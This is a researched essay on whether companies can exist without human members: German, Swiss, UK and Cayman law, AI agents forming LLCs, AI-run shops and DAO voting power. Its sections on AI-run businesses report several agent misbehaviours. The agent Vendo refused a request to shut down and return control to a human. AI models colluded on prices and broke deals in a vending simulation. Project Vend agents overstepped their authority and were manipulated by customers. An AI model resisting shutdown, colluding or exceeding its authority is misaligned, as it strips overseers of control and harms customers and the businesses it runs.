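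Neither Bayern in 2019 nor Fagan, discussing the question in 2026, cites a court decision on an LLC that its founder deliberately left without members and under the control of software. The closest cases involve unplanned gaps in membership. Manns and Todd, law professors at Liberty University, examine what four model statutes provide when an LLC's only member dies, using *L.B. Whitfield, III Family LLC v. Whitfield* as their case study. The usual question after a death is who takes over. A court could borrow reasoning from such cases, but it would still have to decide whether a founder may arrange for nobody to take over.

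## Do legal entities without members already exist?

German lawyers have argued about companies without members for more than a century. In 1915 Max Hachenburg published an article on what happens when a GmbH, the German counterpart of the LLC, acquires its own shares. If it acquires all of them, it has no shareholders left and becomes a Keinmann-GmbH, a "no-man company". Such companies have never mattered much in practice, but they became a standard test for theories of company law. Other legal forms have no owners by design, and some are very common, but the law still requires humans to make the decisions in nearly all of them.

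### How a German company loses its last shareholder

If the sole shareholder of a company leaves her shares to the company in her will, the company owns itself when she dies. Bayern and colleagues explain that the same can happen when a GmbH buys its own shares or takes them back through forfeiture or redemption. German law already accepts companies with one owner. Fleischer (2023) recounts in *The Menagerie of Organizational Forms in German Company Law* that in the early 1900s the Imperial Court of Justice allowed a founder to use a straw man as the second shareholder, and that legislation in 1980 let one person found a GmbH openly.

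Companies with no owner proved harder to accept than companies with one. Some scholars think that a company without shareholders is impossible and that any transaction that would produce one is therefore void. This view works tolerably for a share purchase, which the parties can reverse, but poorly for the widow's will, because inheritance law itself transferred the shares. Hachenburg, by contrast, held that the company could continue indefinitely. The prevailing view is that it can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves.

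Scholars who hold the prevailing view disagree about how dissolution begins. Some think it begins automatically and that the company can continue only if someone (presumably new shareholders who have bought its shares from the company) passes a resolution to continue it. Others think there is only a duty to start dissolution by appointing a temporary director. Automatic dissolution has a definite starting date and spares courts from deciding how long a company may stay ownerless. The American uniform act's 90-day default provides similar certainty.

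There are three objections to letting the company continue permanently. The first is that a company of members must by nature have members, which Bayern and colleagues fairly call somewhat circular. The second is that founders could use a GmbH to avoid the law of foundations, which exists for people who want to dedicate property to a purpose. The third and most serious is that the company has no body able to make its basic decisions. Shareholders normally make these, but on the prevailing view a company can't vote its own shares, so a shareholders' meeting of the widow's firm would have no votes to count.

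### Can software fill the gap?

Bayern and colleagues reply that this last objection is much weaker if software can make decisions. They are right about ordinary business, since a program could choose which lathe the firm should buy. But shareholders also do things that require legal standing, such as appointing a director, and a program has no such standing in German law, however good its judgment is.

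The director must also be human. The *Limited Liability Companies Act*, the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection's English translation of the GmbH statute, allows "only a natural person of full legal capacity" to hold the post. Shareholders who deliberately let an ineligible person run the company can owe it compensation for the damage, but the widow's firm has no shareholders left. When an ordinary GmbH has no director, its shareholders receive legal declarations on its behalf, according to PwC Deutschland's *Die führungslose GmbH* (2025). If the widow's firm lost its only director, nobody could accept even a letter ending its lease until someone appointed a new director.

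Bayern and colleagues mention constitutional doubts about the rule that directors must be human, but note that Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld a similar rule in 2016. The University of Münster's *Subproject 5*, a research project on AI in company law, starts from the hypothesis that lawmakers deliberately reserved governing bodies for humans. German stock corporations face the same restriction. The Max Planck Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2026), which describes a dissertation by Karl Döding, suggests that Germany could come under pressure to relax the restriction if other countries allow AI directors.

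Bayern and colleagues also claim that a GmbH's member must be a natural person, which looks like a mistake. The statute lets "one person or several persons" form a GmbH without requiring them to be human, and Fleischer describes GmbHs owned by public bodies. So a German company can easily have no human member, but it can't lawfully continue without a human director.

### Switzerland and the United Kingdom

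Bayern and colleagues found in 2017 that Swiss law rules out a company that owns itself, because nobody could vote at its annual meeting. For the same reason, a subsidiary can't own all of its parent, so a Swiss founder can't copy Bayern's cross-owned pair. But the Münster researchers consider it at least conceivable that two Delaware corporations could own each other and have AI as their only management, because Delaware lets a corporation do without a board.

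Every Swiss company and foundation must have a supreme governing body made up of humans. They may let software run the business, but this could expose them to liability. A director of a stock corporation who properly delegates management to other people is liable only for failing to choose, instruct and monitor them carefully. If the director delegates to a program instead, courts might not apply this limit and might hold the director liable for the program's decisions. Bayern and colleagues suggest that the shareholder could agree to cover any such claims. Even then, the company would need someone willing to serve as director, though that person's main job might be to stay passive.

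British companies also need at least one human director. The limited liability partnership (LLP) is more flexible, because it needs no separate board and its two required members can both be companies. Those companies could agree to adopt a program's acts as the LLP's own and then stay out of the business, apart from duties such as approving the accounts. The LLP would have no human members, although any British company that is a member would still need a human director.

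Bayern and colleagues also consider a more speculative version, in which both members withdraw at the same moment. A member who lets an LLP operate for more than six months with fewer than two members becomes personally liable, but after a simultaneous exit no member remains to be held liable. The statute also doesn't wind up the LLP automatically. Bayern and colleagues still doubt the arrangement would be stable. A creditor could ask a court to wind up the LLP. With no members to sign its accounts, the LLP would also keep missing its filings until the registrar removed it from the register.

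### "The reality of control"

Under the heading "The Reality of Control", Bayern and colleagues consider an entity that has to adapt to new circumstances after all its human participants have left. For example, the storage company might have to hire a programmer to rewrite its software when its main supplier closes. That programmer could become the only person with any influence over the company, if only by doing the work well or badly. Company law imposes duties on directors and managers but gives the programmer no formal role in the company's decisions.

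The 2017 paper predicted that AI would remain specialized and dependent on human help for the foreseeable future. Current AI systems can write and repair code, so the company might not need the programmer. But someone could still control the account or the machines the software runs on.

Conversely, human directors can hold office but simply follow the software. Bayern and colleagues suggest looking at how often decision-makers consult an AI system, what they ask it, and how often they cite its answers to justify a decision. They worry that people who routinely consult the system will come to defer to it, as drivers who are supposed to supervise a self-driving car can. A rule requiring a human director therefore ensures that somebody is legally responsible and able to intervene, but that person, like the passive Swiss director, may have steering power and never use it.

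### Foundations and charities

A foundation is property that a founder has dedicated to a purpose. It never has members, so none have to leave for it to become memberless. Bayern and colleagues report that a Swiss foundation needs a board of at least three human trustees and is under permanent government supervision.

Foundations can own ordinary businesses. According to Fleischer, Germany has more than 300 foundations tied to companies, and some estimates exceed 700. They often serve as long-term anchor shareholders. If such a foundation owns all of a company, the chain of ownership ends at the foundation, which has no owner. This is true even if the company uses no advanced software.

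A Swiss foundation can have an eccentric purpose, but it has to benefit someone. That can be the general public, as when a foundation maintains a public garden. When a foundation exists to preserve a business, the Federal Supreme Court treats everyone with a stake in the business as a beneficiary. A foundation that ran the storage service for its users would probably qualify. One that kept a program going just for its own sake might not, because it would arguably benefit nobody.

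A founder can also keep control of an entity without being a member of it. Liechtenstein's establishment, or Anstalt, comes from the country's 1926 company code and can exist with or without members. Fleischer explains that the holders of the founder's rights form its supreme body and remain in charge after it is set up, unlike the founder of a foundation.

The dog shelter described at the beginning has no owner. It is an American nonprofit corporation without voting members, and the directors of such corporations usually choose their own successors. No member can sue them for neglecting the dogs, so holding them to their charitable purpose is mainly the state attorney general's job. Bayern and colleagues imagine going further. The Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, has a board, officers and employees, but a founder who didn't trust people to maintain such an archive forever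 might commit money to software that would do it instead. That archive would be unusual because it had no board, not because it had no owner.

### Purpose trusts and the Cayman foundation company

A trust is usually not a legal person, so the trustees own the assets and sign contracts in their own names. In an ordinary private trust, they hold the property for beneficiaries, who can take them to court. A trust can also be set up for a purpose, with no beneficiaries to sue the trustees. If the purpose is charitable, the attorney general can act. For other purposes, some jurisdictions, including the Cayman Islands, provide for an "enforcer" to hold the trustees to the purpose. *Cayman Islands*, a guide by the law firm Mourant, suggests that a foundation company can serve as the enforcer, so an entity that may have no owners can supervise the trustees.

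The Cayman foundation company dates from 2017, and many DAOs use one to sign contracts and own property. It is probably the closest thing in established law to the company Bayern wants. The law firm Conyers (2025) notes that it begins with at least one member, like other Cayman companies. Under the Cayman Islands' *Foundation Companies Act (2025 Revision)* (2025), it may then cease to have members if its memorandum allows this and it keeps at least one supervisor. Losing its members doesn't affect its existence or powers. For foundation companies, the Act therefore settles whether an entity can continue without members, a question Bayern and Scherer argued about at length. The law firm Ogier describes foundation companies as possible "ownerless" vehicles.

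Several people take the members' place. Directors normally manage the company. A supervisor has an unconditional right to attend and vote at general meetings, but may have no duty to supervise. The company must always have a licensed secretary, who checks donations against the laws on money laundering and terrorism. Directors can face up to five years in prison if the company accepts a donation without the secretary's clearance.

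Steering power may lie elsewhere, because the constitution can let anyone amend the memorandum or appoint and remove directors. A founder could keep these powers without being a member. The company can also have private bylaws, which its directors must follow as far as the law and the constitution allow. A bylaw could require them to carry out the result of a token vote, or perhaps a program's output. This would resemble Bayern's operating agreement, except that human directors would carry out the program's instructions and would have to refuse any that were unlawful.

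Enforcement can be weaker than these titles suggest. The company has a duty to pursue its stated objects only if its memorandum declares that duty and provides for somebody who can sue to enforce it. Beneficiaries have no rights by default. Supervisors can sue directors on the company's behalf, but a supervisor may also be a director. If one person held both posts and the constitution gave nobody else the right to sue, only the defendant could bring the case. The objects needn't benefit anyone, so the program that ran for its own sake might be acceptable in the Cayman Islands, though it is doubtful in Switzerland.

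If the company's objects become impossible, unlawful or obsolete, the secretary can normally ask a court to resolve the problem, and the court may rewrite the constitution in line with its general intent. The islands' law on disclosing beneficial owners also applies. But the Act doesn't require a supervisor to be human, so another company could presumably hold the post, and anyone looking for a person would then have to investigate that company too.

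The table sets these forms beside the memberless LLC as Bayern designed it. Details vary with the jurisdiction and the founding documents.

| Entity | Owners | Human deciders | Human enforcers | Who can dissolve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German GmbH without shareholders | None | At least one director | Creditors, for their own claims | Dissolution is automatic or begins with a temporary director; scholars disagree |
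| Swiss foundation | None | At least three trustees | Government supervisors | The supervisory authority or a court |
| US nonprofit corporation without members | None | Board of directors | State attorney general | The board or a court |
| Purpose trust | None apart from the trustees, who hold legal title | Trustees | An enforcer, or the attorney general if the purpose is charitable | Whoever the trust deed empowers, or a court |
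| Cayman foundation company | None, once its members have left | Directors | Supervisors and others whom the constitution names | Whoever the constitution empowers, or a court |
| Memberless LLC run by software | None | None required | None inside the company | The state, for example over unpaid fees |

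## Have AI agents founded or run companies of their own?

On May 1, 2026, ClawBank, a project that builds financial tools for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a company. JBizNews reports that ClawBank cited an Ohio registration for Aineko LLC and said nobody had directly instructed the agent to form it. ClawBank also said Manfred had obtained a tax number. Bayern's design needs a human founder who sets up the software and then leaves. If ClawBank's account is right, Manfred formed the company without such a founder.

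### Who is behind Aineko LLC?

*Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post by the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz, gives the boldest version of the story. An EIN (employer identification number) is the nine-digit number a business uses for federal taxes. According to the post, no human typed the answers into the tax authority's online form, the number came back in seconds, and Manfred then opened a federally insured bank account in the LLC's name. Justice Conder, the developer behind ClawBank, calls the result a "zero-human company."

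Claw Times, a website that covers AI agents, also says that no human told Manfred what to do at any step and that the LLC "belongs to the agent itself." But it adds that the law allows this only if a human co-signs the initial filing, which implies that somebody did. Claw Times quotes Conder's slightly more careful statement to the news site CoinDesk that "to the company's knowledge" no AI agent had previously formed its own corporation autonomously.

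Neither JBizNews nor Claw Times reports who signed the Ohio filing, who the company's member is, or whose name is on the tax form. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1706.16 Articles of organization* (2021), "one or more persons" must execute the document that creates an LLC. Under *Section 1706.01 Limited liability company definitions* (2021), members and managers must be persons too, and the definition of a person, like Iowa's, doesn't mention software. Manfred may well have filled in the form, but it is hard to see how it could be the organizer or the owner.

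Finding the Ohio filing might not reveal who formed or owns Aineko. The filing has to name the company and its registered agent, but not its members, and the organizer could be another company. Conder has a company, Fraction Software LLC, in Kent, Ohio. He or his firm may have formed Aineko, but that is a guess.

The tax number is better evidence. The IRS's *Instructions for Form SS-4* (2025) require every applicant except a government body to name a "responsible party," a natural person who ultimately owns or controls the entity and has enough power over its money to direct how it is used. The applicant must normally give that person's Social Security number or individual taxpayer number. Applications take about four business days by fax and about four weeks by mail, so a number that arrived in seconds must have come through the online system. The owner or principal officer can use that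 system only with a valid taxpayer number.

The human can't be a stand-in either, because the IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* bars applications by nominees, meaning people who have limited authority while an entity is being formed and little or no control over its assets. So either a human controls Aineko's funds, or somebody filled in the form incorrectly. The EIN is not evidence of Manfred's legal standing, since the IRS also issues EINs to the estates of dead people.

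This rule would also cause trouble for Bayern's storage company. An entity must report a change of responsible party within 60 days, and after the founder left there might be no new responsible party to name.

According to JBizNews, Manfred claimed in a manifesto to have a bank account, and the manifesto came out before the Ohio registration. If that order is right, the account can't originally have been Aineko's. Manfred also promised in the manifesto that "a company will have to work for you," but it is unclear whether Aineko has ever had a customer. Conder said in May that Manfred could already trade more than 30 cryptocurrencies, and da Costa, in *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet*, reported that its full trading abilities would launch at the end of that month. It is unclear whether that launch took place.

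### Services that sell company formation to agents

Other firms offer something similar as an ordinary product and are more open about the human involved. Meow, a financial technology company that works with partner banks, began offering company formation on May 28, 2026. Its announcement, *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026), says that "each agent can run its own LLC" and that an agent can form the LLC, open its bank account, issue its first card and send its first invoice, all in one conversation.

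Meow says that only the identity check requires a human. *Business Banking Account for an LLC* (Arvanaghi, 2026) explains that the agent sends a link to the company's human owner, who enters a Social Security number, photographs a driver's license and takes a selfie. This takes about five minutes. If another LLC owns the company, the bank wants the ownership traced up to natural persons, which would be impossible for Bayern's cross-owned pair because each company is owned by the other.

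Meow's default settings also keep the owner in control of the money. The agent can see balances and prepare payments, but a human must approve each payment. The approval rule is part of the agent's access key, so nobody can bypass it by persuading the agent. An owner can remove the approval step by choosing "full autonomy", but can still revoke the key, which ends the agent's access immediately.

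*Form Your LLC in Claude* (Crawford 2026), a walkthrough published by Meow, shows how little the human may have to do. Crawford answered four questions (the type of company, the state, the name and the owner) and verified his identity on his phone. The agent filed the Delaware papers, applied for the tax number, opened the account, issued a card with a $5,000 monthly limit, and sent an invoice to a friend who had agreed to receive one. Crawford is plainly the owner, but someone who considered only who carried out the steps might credit the agent with almost everything.

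Naïve, a competitor, announced its own service on May 2. In *Introducing /llc*, Dorje (2026) complains that existing services require a human founder, which makes the agent an assistant at best. Yet Naïve first checks the identity of every founder, and a partner firm, Doola, then submits the papers. Dorje says an AI agent can legally form an LLC "when the filing principal is a properly verified human or entity."

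Naïve provides a registered agent for each company and scans any court papers so that the AI agent can read them, a feature that would have helped Bayern in 2014. Dorje also suggests forming a "fleet" of companies, one for each AI-run business. The IRS issues only one EIN per responsible party per day, but one person could still be the responsible party for up to 365 new companies in an ordinary year, which is a lot for one person to watch.

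### A shop in an office fridge

The best-documented attempt to have an AI agent run a business is Project Vend, which Anthropic began in 2025 with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. The agent, a version of Anthropic's model Claude that staff called Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the office messaging system.

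The first phase lasted about a month, according to Al-Sibai, and lost money. Anthropic reports that Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave employees a 25% discount, although nearly all its customers were employees. It also passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online. Staff at Andon Labs, who supervised the agent, restocked the fridge and secretly posed as the wholesaler. The agent's email tool couldn't send real emails, so some of its apparent exchanges with outsiders were with these staff.

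For the second phase, the company used newer models and better tools, and opened machines in New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss became rare, but it gives the totals only in charts. Seymour Cash, a second AI agent that Anthropic had installed as chief executive, wrote in one message that revenue for the quarter was $2,649 against a target of $15,000. Cash was supposed to impose discipline, but it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it denied, so the profits may have come despite its management.

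People supervised and corrected the agents throughout. Anthropic deliberately gave Claudius no way to make payments, so a person checked every purchase. An employee pointed out that a plan to lock in the price of onions would break a 1958 law against onion futures, and Cash canceled it. Another explained that Claudius had no authority to hire a security guard, especially at $10 an hour. Claudius also confused a vote on the chief executive's name with a vote on who should hold the job, and announced that an employee called Mihir had won. The project's overseers had to take control back. Anthropic doesn't say how many times people intervened, but says the agents needed "a great deal of human support."

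Customers could also change what the shop sold and what it charged by talking to Claudius, and they did so constantly, often for fun. When reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* got a machine with a starting balance of $1,000, the AI ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Futurism describes the result as financial ruin. The people with the most influence over that machine would not have appeared on a list of its owners and managers. They decided where the money went for a while, but it would be odd to treat them as the shop's directors, because their influence was temporary and came from a weakness in the agent.

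Simulations remove these helpers and hecklers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by Andon Labs in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year and deals with difficult suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports scores from a version with competing machines. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, or about 18% of that estimate, although competition probably makes the comparison unfair to the AI. The models also began coordinating prices by email, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price that it soon undercut. Newer models may well earn more, but these results suggest that an AI business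 left entirely alone in mid-2026 would at best have survived on thin margins.

### Who owns Luna's shop?

Andon Market, a physical shop run by an AI agent called Luna, opened on April 1, 2026, in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighborhood. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, advertised for staff and interviewed applicants. *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a *New York Times* report published in The Star, described a shop with far too many candles, four copies of a book about mushrooms and no price tags.

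Andon Market's website calls the shop "AI-owned" and gives Luna's title as "Owner." But Luna isn't a legal person, so it can't own a shop under current law. The legal owner is almost certainly Andon Labs, and through it the company's shareholders. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson acknowledged that the company had to sign the lease. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs also formally employs the two full-time workers Luna hired, with guaranteed pay.

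Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post Luna wrote 13 days after the opening, argues instead that the important question is who owns the outcomes, and that if the shop fails, the failure will be Luna's. This may describe how Andon Labs has set up the experiment, but if the shop fails, Andon Labs loses the $100,000 and is still the tenant.

Andon Labs can also overrule Luna. Petersson said that Luna "has full autonomy" apart from the lease, but Moneywise, which quotes him, adds that the company's operations team still approves significant purchases. According to the post, Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and takes problems such as a broken checkout tool to "the Board." When someone online asked for logs separating human decisions from Luna's, Luna replied with examples, including orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, but gave no count.

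Even a full log would not settle how to weigh the decisions. Suppose that in one week Luna makes 200 small decisions that spend $2,000 in total, and Andon Labs approves a single order for $5,000. Luna made more than 99% of the decisions, but humans approved 71% of the spending. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for major decisions and unsupervised spending that would at least keep the large order from being lost among the small purchases.

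Pirate Wires reports that Luna decided to fire an employee over repeated lateness and other problems. Andon Labs believes this is the first time an AI boss has fired a human. Since Andon Labs is the formal employer, the dismissal was presumably the company's own act legally, which makes the company answerable for it even if nobody there would have made the same choice.

Little has been reported about the financial results. The post says that revenue was growing but gives no figure. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. It also mentions scheduling mistakes and large unnecessary orders. It is unclear whether the store made a profit in that time.

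Andon Labs's Y Combinator entry describes the company's goal as "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls the safety of having humans in the loop "a mirage." The company also runs a café in Stockholm. An AI agent recruited the barista, and the café passed a Swedish labor inspection. Petersson told Lichtenberg that these businesses have no human decision-makers, which may be nearly true of day-to-day decisions.

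Another of the company's agents, Vendo, bought supplies for a *Fortune* conference. When a member of the magazine's staff asked it to shut itself down and hand control back to a human, it refused. The refusal is less alarming than it sounds, because Vendo had also rejected a forged letter that claimed to authorize a request, and an agent running a shop would be useless if it closed whenever a customer asked. Whether a person can stop an agent depends less on what it says when asked than on who controls the computer it runs on, the bank account and the lease.

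### Where the humans are

The table gives the most likely answers for the real businesses. The entries for Aineko are inferences from Ohio law and the tax rules, because its owner has not come forward.

| Case | Is a human a member or owner? | Does a human steer? | Does a human benefit? | Can a human stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aineko LLC | Probably, directly or through another company | Somebody should be able to, if the tax form is accurate | Probably Conder, at least through publicity for ClawBank | Yes: whoever controls its funds, its bank or the state |
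| LLC formed through Meow or Naïve | Yes, normally the verified founders | Yes, though they can leave daily decisions to the agent | Yes, the owners | Yes: the owners, a bank or the state |
| Project Vend | Yes, through the companies behind it | Yes: staff checked purchases, and customers talked the agent into deals | Yes: the companies got research, and customers got bargains | Yes, Anthropic and Andon Labs |
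| Andon Market | Almost certainly, through Andon Labs | Yes, on large purchases; Luna makes most small decisions | Yes: Andon Labs, the staff and the landlord | Yes, Andon Labs |

A company closer to Bayern's than any of these could arise by accident. Suppose the sole owner of an LLC formed through Meow turns on full autonomy and then dies. The agent could keep paying suppliers and sending invoices, while the heirs may never have heard of the company. Under the uniform act, they would usually have 90 days to admit a new member. Until someone told the bank about the death, it would still have a verified human owner on file for the account.

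## Who controls decentralized autonomous organizations, and who answers for them?

A DAO is unlikely to lose its last human in that way, because thousands of people may hold its tokens, but it is unclear how much those people decide. Most of them don't vote, a few often have enough tokens to outvote the rest, and somebody may keep a key that can be used without a vote.

### From a proposal to a payment

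Compound, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, follows a fairly typical governance procedure. Depositors earn interest from borrowers, and holders of the governance token, COMP, vote on upgrades and on the use of the common fund. In 2024, anyone who controlled at least 25,000 votes could submit a proposal, which had to contain the exact instructions for the contracts to execute. After a review period of about two days, the contract recorded how many votes each account had, so tokens bought later did not count in that vote. Voting then lasted about three days.

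A proposal needed more votes for than against to pass, and at least 400,000 in favor. This minimum, the quorum, is meant to stop a handful of people from passing something while nobody else is paying attention. A successful proposal then waited two more days in a "timelock" before anyone could trigger it, which gave users who disliked the result time to withdraw their money.

Unlike Compound, many DAOs vote off the blockchain, usually on a website called Snapshot, where voting is free but the vote can't move money by itself. The result is an instruction to the people who hold the keys to the fund, normally through a "multisig", an account that needs signatures from several of them. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes two DAOs, Illuvium and ParagonsDAO, whose token holders elect seven-member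 councils in off-chain votes for six-month terms. The outgoing members have to hand over the keys themselves, so a council that lost an election and refused to leave would still have them.

### What happened to The DAO

The first famous DAO was called The DAO. Developers at Slock.it, a German start-up, designed it as an investment fund without managers. People sent it ether, Ethereum's currency, and received tokens that let them vote on which projects it would finance. According to a 2017 report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), it sold about 1.15 billion tokens between April 30 and May 28, 2016, for about 12 million ether, then worth around $150 million. That was roughly a seventh of all ether at the time.

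The DAO's program could pay an address only if a group of "curators" had approved it. Slock.it had chosen these curators, many of whom were well known in the Ethereum community.

On June 17, before The DAO had financed a single project, an attacker began draining it. A token holder who disliked the majority's plans could leave and take a share of the ether into a new "child" DAO. But the code paid out the ether before it reduced the holder's recorded balance. The attacker's program called the withdrawal function repeatedly before the first call had finished, so each withdrawal was based on a balance that hadn't yet been reduced. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, close to a third of the fund.

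The token holders could do very little. Their formal remedy was a proposal, which needed at least two weeks of debate, and withdrawals didn't need the curators' approval. But the code locked the ether in the child DAO for about four weeks, so the attacker couldn't spend it yet. Meanwhile, a group of volunteer programmers exploited the same flaw to take most of the remaining ether before anyone else could, intending to return it.

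Ethereum's developers first planned a software update that would freeze the stolen ether, but dropped it when researchers found that attackers could use it to clog the network. They then wrote a more drastic update that would move the ether to a refund contract, where token holders could reclaim their money. In an informal poll weighted by ether, about 87% favored the refund, though the voters held only about 5% of all ether. On July 20 most of the network adopted the update. It left the theft in the ledger's history but changed the balances, using a one-time exception to move ether without a valid signature from the account that held it. Those who objected kept running the old software, and their version of the ledger survives as Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker still had the ether.

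The organization had no manager and no emergency switch, but people were still able to undo what had happened to it. They did this from outside, by agreeing to run different software on the underlying network, and holding tokens gave no one a special say. This way of stopping an organization is clumsy because thousands of people have to act together, and they have been reluctant to do so since. When a bug in other contracts locked up more than 500,000 ether in 2017, the owners asked for a similar exception and didn't get one.

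The SEC also concluded in its report that voting had given the token holders no meaningful control, partly because the curators screened the proposals and partly because the holders were scattered and anonymous, which made it hard for them to act together.

### Who holds the votes?

Most DAOs today have more safeguards than The DAO had, and some of those safeguards concentrate power. Pahari and colleagues studied 48 public, active DAOs on Ethereum with very large funds, using blockchain data from September 1, 2025. In 39 of them, the ten largest holders had more than half the voting power.

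One cause is that owning a token often isn't enough to vote. In 36 of the 48, owners must first register the account holding their tokens. The purpose is sensible, because a DAO shouldn't vote with tokens in its own treasury or with tokens that employees haven't earned yet. But on average only 21% of the other tokens were registered. At Goldfinch, which requires an identity check, the figure was 0.43%.

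Many of the missing votes belong to people who keep their tokens on an exchange. In 14 of the 36 DAOs with a voting register, Pahari and colleagues found more tokens held by exchanges and by trading or lending programs than on the register. It is unclear who should vote with these tokens. In 2022 Binance, the largest exchange, registered its customers' tokens in the DAO of Uniswap, a trading program. After an outcry, it withdrew the registration and called it a mistake. Lido, a DAO that pools people's ether to earn rewards for helping to run Ethereum, has no register. Binance was the largest holder of Lido's tokens, and Pahari and colleagues conclude that it could guarantee the outcome of a Lido vote by taking part.

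Another safeguard is staking, or locking up tokens to vote with them. It deters people from buying tokens, using the votes to take the treasury's money and then selling the tokens. Pahari and colleagues cite a study of 28 attacks on DAOs, ten of which relied on buying votes in the open market. In their own sample, none of the DAOs with staking had suffered such an attack. But when the lock lasts for years, owners who want the DAO's profits without the wait hand their tokens, and the votes that come with them, to an intermediary. The intermediary keeps the tokens locked, passes on most of the profits and gives the owners a substitute token that they can sell.

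| DAO | Longest lock | Intermediary | Its share of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 4 years | Convex | 53% |
| Angle | 4 years | StakeDAO | 57% |
| Balancer | 1 year | Aura | 65% |
| Frax | 4 years | Convex | 46% |

A single account with 53% of Curve's votes belongs to Convex, a second DAO whose own governance token holders vote on how to cast those votes. Finding the humans who control Curve therefore requires finding out who controls Convex.

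Delegation also concentrates votes, though less consistently. A holder who has no time to read proposals can lend votes to a delegate and take them back at any time. This raises participation, but most DAOs require holders to give all their votes to one delegate, so popular delegates accumulate them. At Gitcoin, the ten largest delegates together held a share of votes 19.5 percentage points higher than the ten largest direct voters did. In about 40% of the DAOs that allow delegation, the difference was negligible. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) points to the websites where people choose delegates as a cause. These sites list delegates by voting power, by number of supporters or at random, and offer little help in finding one who shares the holder's views.

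Turnout is low almost everywhere. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, cites a study in which average participation was 6.3% and the top tenth of voters had 76.2% of the voting power. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) found that between September 2020 and April 2022, the largest voter on Uniswap cast, on average, 46% of all the votes on a proposal, though concentration gradually declined over that period.

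These figures count accounts rather than people, and an exchange's account might hold the tokens of a million customers. Large holders also disagree with one another, so ten accounts that together hold a majority are a ruling group only if they vote together, which they sometimes do.

### How a minority won $24 million at Compound

In July 2024 a group called the Golden Boys, led by a trader known as Humpy, proposed that Compound move 499,000 COMP, then worth about $24 million, into an investment vault the group had set up. Earlier versions of the proposal had failed, but this one passed on July 28 by 682,191 votes to 633,636.

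Compound has 10 million tokens, so turnout was about 13%, and less than 7% of the tokens was enough to win. The group's side alone cast well over the 400,000 votes needed for a quorum. Critics called this an attack. Humpy denied it, and the group had followed the procedure at every step.

Besides letting users withdraw deposits, the timelock gave the two sides time to bargain. Two days after the vote, the group agreed to cancel the proposal in return for a plan to pay part of Compound's reserves to people who lock up their COMP. A few large holders had won the money in a vote and then given it up in a negotiation with a few other people, while the great majority of token holders took no part in either.

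### Power that needs no votes

Some people can act without winning a vote. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has a DAO with an elected Security Council of twelve members, and in an emergency nine of them can change the network's core programs immediately. Compound's "pause guardian" has the narrower power to suspend functions such as new borrowing. It can't set interest rates or spend the common fund.

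Developers have a less visible kind of influence, because token holders can choose only among proposals that somebody has written, and few of them have the skill to write one that will run safely. Developers often have votes as well. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a review of research on democracy in DAOs, reports an analysis of 872 DAOs in which the project's own contributors (its owners, administrators and developers, among others) had enough votes on average to steer 7.54% of the DAOs by themselves. This figure measures only their voting power, not their control over what gets built.

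Most token holders also reach the contracts through a website run by a company. Tally, whose site served Arbitrum, Uniswap and more than 500 other projects, shut down in March 2026, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, a commentator's review. Such a closure doesn't change the contracts, and a programmer can still send them a vote directly, but everyone else depends on a company staying in business to be able to vote.

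### Does AI govern any DAO?

Software that can read every proposal is an obvious remedy for low turnout. *DAO-AI* (Xia et al., 2025) describes one attempt, in which AI agents voted on 3,383 past proposals from eight major DAOs, and reports that their votes agreed closely with the real outcomes. This is a modest success, because a few large voters probably decided many of those outcomes, and an agent that reproduces them has learned to agree with those voters.

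*DAO-AI* is one of five systems for AI governance that Xia and colleagues reviewed in May 2026. Another turns plain-language requests into executable proposals, and a third sorts AI agents by risk so that the riskier ones get closer oversight. None of the five had run in a working DAO with real stakes. That finding applies only to systems from the research literature, and AI had already cast real votes elsewhere.

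The largest such experiment happened at Arbitrum, almost by accident. In September 2024 its token holders voted to lend the votes of 7 million ARB, the DAO's token, to a project called Event Horizon for one year, to give a say to community members who had ideas but little money. *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* reports that the project was supposed to attract 2,625 participants but got 10 to 15 per proposal. Event Horizon then turned to AI agents, and voters per proposal rose to between 80 and 90, nearly all of them agents.

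Nobody had asked the DAO to approve the change. In May 2025, L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* proposed that token holders either approve it or take back the votes. L2BEAT is a research group and an Arbitrum delegate. By then, Event Horizon was the 19th largest delegate. According to Dune's *Arbitrum DAO*, delegates had about 320 million votes in total in March 2025, so the AI agents were voting with roughly 2% of the total, too little to control the DAO but enough to decide a close vote.

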